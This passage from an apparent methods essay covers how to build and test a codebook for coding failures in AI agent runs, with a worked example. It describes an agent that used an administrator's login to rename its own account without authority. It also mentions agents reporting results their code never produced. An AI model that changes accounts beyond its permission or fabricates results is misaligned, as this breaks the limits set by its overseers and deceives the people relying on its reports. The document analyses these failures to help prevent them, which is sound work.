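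The pilot covered 20 runs of varied length, and the coders reported 14 points where the vocabulary did not fit. Some runs reached a correct answer through a failed process. In others, contrary evidence was available before the agent made the error, or the run had both a crash in the model provider's service and a fabricated answer. For most of the misfits, Wang and colleagues added a value or a rule. They also created the field for harness faults, which later exposed the answers that no agent had produced. Without the pilot, coders would have had to give these cases unsuitable labels. However, the 20 pilot runs stayed in the final sample, so about a fifth of the records come from runs that had shaped the protocol.

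The main weakness is still that one instance of Claude coded each run, with no test of agreement between coders. Wang and colleagues expect that a human check might change some of the labels for kind of fault. Every record passed their automatic checks for being filled in correctly, but a record with wrong labels could also pass. They also compared the origins they coded with the human labels in Who&When, but that tests only one field. They published no figures for the disagreement that led to the decision tree, from either before or after its introduction, so readers can't tell how much the tree helped.

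A codebook with 38 fields may also be too long for people to use. Barke and colleagues' coders needed over 20 minutes per run to fill in a far simpler record. A smaller team could keep the seven fields in the table and add others only when someone has a use for them.

### Evidential status

Wang and colleagues mark each link in an episode as observed, supported by intervention, or hypothesised. A codebook can extend this to every causal label and add a fourth value:

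- **Observed:** the record shows the condition, and shows a later step using or depending on it.
- **Supported by intervention:** a replay with a proper control changed the outcome.
- **Hypothesised:** the cause fits the record, and the coder can name a check that might refute it.
- **Undetermined:** the record does not allow a choice between two or more causes, which the coder lists.

"Observed" is easy to overrate, because only the second status supports a claim that the run would otherwise have succeeded.

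The UPLOADS trial shows why coders need such a field. Goode and colleagues told them not to go beyond the incident reports, but one coder blamed the government and regulators in every incident because the sector had no "enforceable standards". Others reasoned that if an instructor had problems, the managers must have had some too. These guesses may have been sensible, but the totals did not separate them from causes that the reports described. Goode and colleagues suggest adding criteria for when there is enough evidence to name a cause.

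The codebook must treat "undetermined" as an acceptable answer, or coders will guess to avoid it. If it is the most common value for a field, the team probably needs better records more than better coders. It can also inflate agreement, because two coders who both choose it count as agreeing even though neither identified a cause. The team should therefore report agreement on causes with and without these cases. Nobody has measured whether coders assign the statuses consistently.

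### Designing the reliability test

The coders in a reliability test should resemble the codebook's future users and should not have written it. They should work alone, without seeing draft labels, from the raw trajectories, including the harness logs and the files the agent produced. Summaries hide some failures completely. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* notes that an agent may report a result its code never produced, which a coder can discover only by comparing the report with the code and logs. At least some of the runs should come from a model and harness that were not used to build the categories.

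The team should calculate agreement for each field before the coders discuss anything, starting with whether they marked the same events. It should also calculate a confidence interval for each figure. If two coders agree on 80% of 50 runs, a rough 95% interval is 69% to 91%. With 200 runs, it is 74% to 86%. Rare categories also require the larger sample, because a label that applies to 5% of runs will appear in only about two or three of 50. When each run contains several events, the team should calculate the interval by resampling whole runs, since events in the same run are not independent.

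The UPLOADS trial followed much of this advice. Fourteen outdoor professionals, all with some responsibility for risk, coded ten one-page incident reports. The scheme had ten broad categories, divided twice into finer ones, with 325 codes at the most detailed level. Agreement on the broad categories was reasonable. But for the first incident, the coders used 81 detailed codes, and on average only 17% of the coders chose each one. They were unanimous only on fatigue. Goode and colleagues had expected each report to take about 20 minutes, but many coders needed more than an hour.

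The trial was worth doing because the scheme was still a prototype. The team later reduced it to two levels, and Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested that version in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*. The finer level averaged 67.6% and 70.8%, which they did not consider consistently acceptable. They concluded that the scheme still needed work, so one round of revision may not be enough.

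In *The Creation of a New Minor Event Coding System*, Wallace, Ross and Davies (2002) tested the scheme that a British nuclear organisation used for minor events, found that its causal codes were not reliable, and started again. They built a model of how people act in that industry, derived possible errors from the model, and derived new codes from those errors. They describe the results of a second reliability trial as very encouraging, and the industry began to adopt the system after a six-month pilot. Their success suggests that categories need not come from open notes, as long as someone tests them. Because they replaced the model and the codes together, we can't tell from the trial which change made the difference.

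### Merging categories that coders confuse

When coders keep confusing two categories, the simplest remedy is to merge them. In the UPLOADS trial, many coders could not reliably distinguish broken equipment from equipment that someone had used incorrectly. Coders of agent runs may have the same trouble with faulty and misused tools. Suppose two coders classify 100 failures as follows:

| | Second coder: tool faulty | Second coder: tool misused | Second coder: other |
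|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: tool faulty** | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| **First coder: tool misused** | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| **First coder: other** | 1 | 1 | 35 |

The coders agree on 70 failures, and kappa is 0.55. If the team merges the first two categories into "tool problem", they agree on 95 and kappa rises to 0.89. But a developer who reads "tool problem" can't tell whether to repair the tool or change how the agent uses it. Goode and colleagues likewise say of their broadest level that learning "equipment" was the key factor in 1,000 incidents would hardly help anyone prevent another.

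Merging two categories is harmless if both lead to the same repair. Goode and colleagues' coders often recorded an instructor's tiredness as both "fatigue" and "mental fatigue", and combining these would lose little. If the repairs differ, the team should look for a rule that separates the categories before merging them. For tools, the rule could be that the coder resends the same valid request in a test environment and codes the tool as faulty only if it fails again. This test would miss a temporary fault, so the coder would also need to check the tool's log.

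When the records lack the evidence for a rule that separates two categories, the codebook can keep both under a broader category and let coders stop there, as UPLOADS did for reports that mentioned only "a problem with the equipment". The team can publish counts for the broader category and use the finer labels, where coders could assign them, to look for individual repairs.

### The Alex Turner run coded in full

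The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" also wrote to the wrong colleague in the same run. Wang and colleagues treat this as one episode that starts with the renaming. The table codes the two failures in separate columns because the record doesn't establish that the renaming led the agent to write to the wrong colleague.

| Field | Account changed without authority | Repository not copied, server not started |
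|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Intrusion: renamed its own account | Wrong object: wrote to Mike Chen; repetition: 81 waiting replies; omission of both required results |
| Origin | Choice to edit the staff directory instead of searching it | Message to Mike Chen; link to the renaming undetermined |
| Kind of fault | Decision | Integration: the agent did not use the name in the message header |
| Propagation | Directory listed two Alex Turners (observed) | Agent believed it had asked Turner and kept waiting (observed) |
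| Symptom | Account still renamed at the end | Run ended after 22 minutes with nothing delivered |
| Contrary evidence | Duplicate name in the directory; not used | Mike Chen's name in the header; not used |
| Detection and response | None | None |
| Contributing factors | Administrator's login (observed); no rule against changing accounts (hypothesised) | No check of the recipient (hypothesised); no limit on waiting, which prolonged the failure (observed) |
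| Reason for the agent's error | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Candidate controls | Block changes to the directory | Compare intended and actual recipient; call for help after repeated waiting |
| Would restoring the agent's own state be enough? | No, the account would stay renamed | Untested |

No entry has the status "supported by intervention", because nobody has replayed the run.

Another coder could reasonably dispute the kind of fault in the first column. Fabrication comes before decisions in the decision tree, and the agent did enter a false name in the directory. Xu and colleagues, who described the renaming as a fake shortcut, might well have classified it as fabrication. Before the reliability test, the team should add a one-sentence rule to the codebook on whether fabrication covers false entries that an agent creates as well as false statements about what it has observed.

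The developers can act on this record without knowing why the agent renamed itself, because the candidate controls don't depend on the reason. Replays with an ordinary login would help them decide which control matters more. If the agent wrote to the wrong colleague about as often with an ordinary login as with the administrator's, the renaming probably didn't cause that mistake, and the recipient check would do more to get the repository copied.
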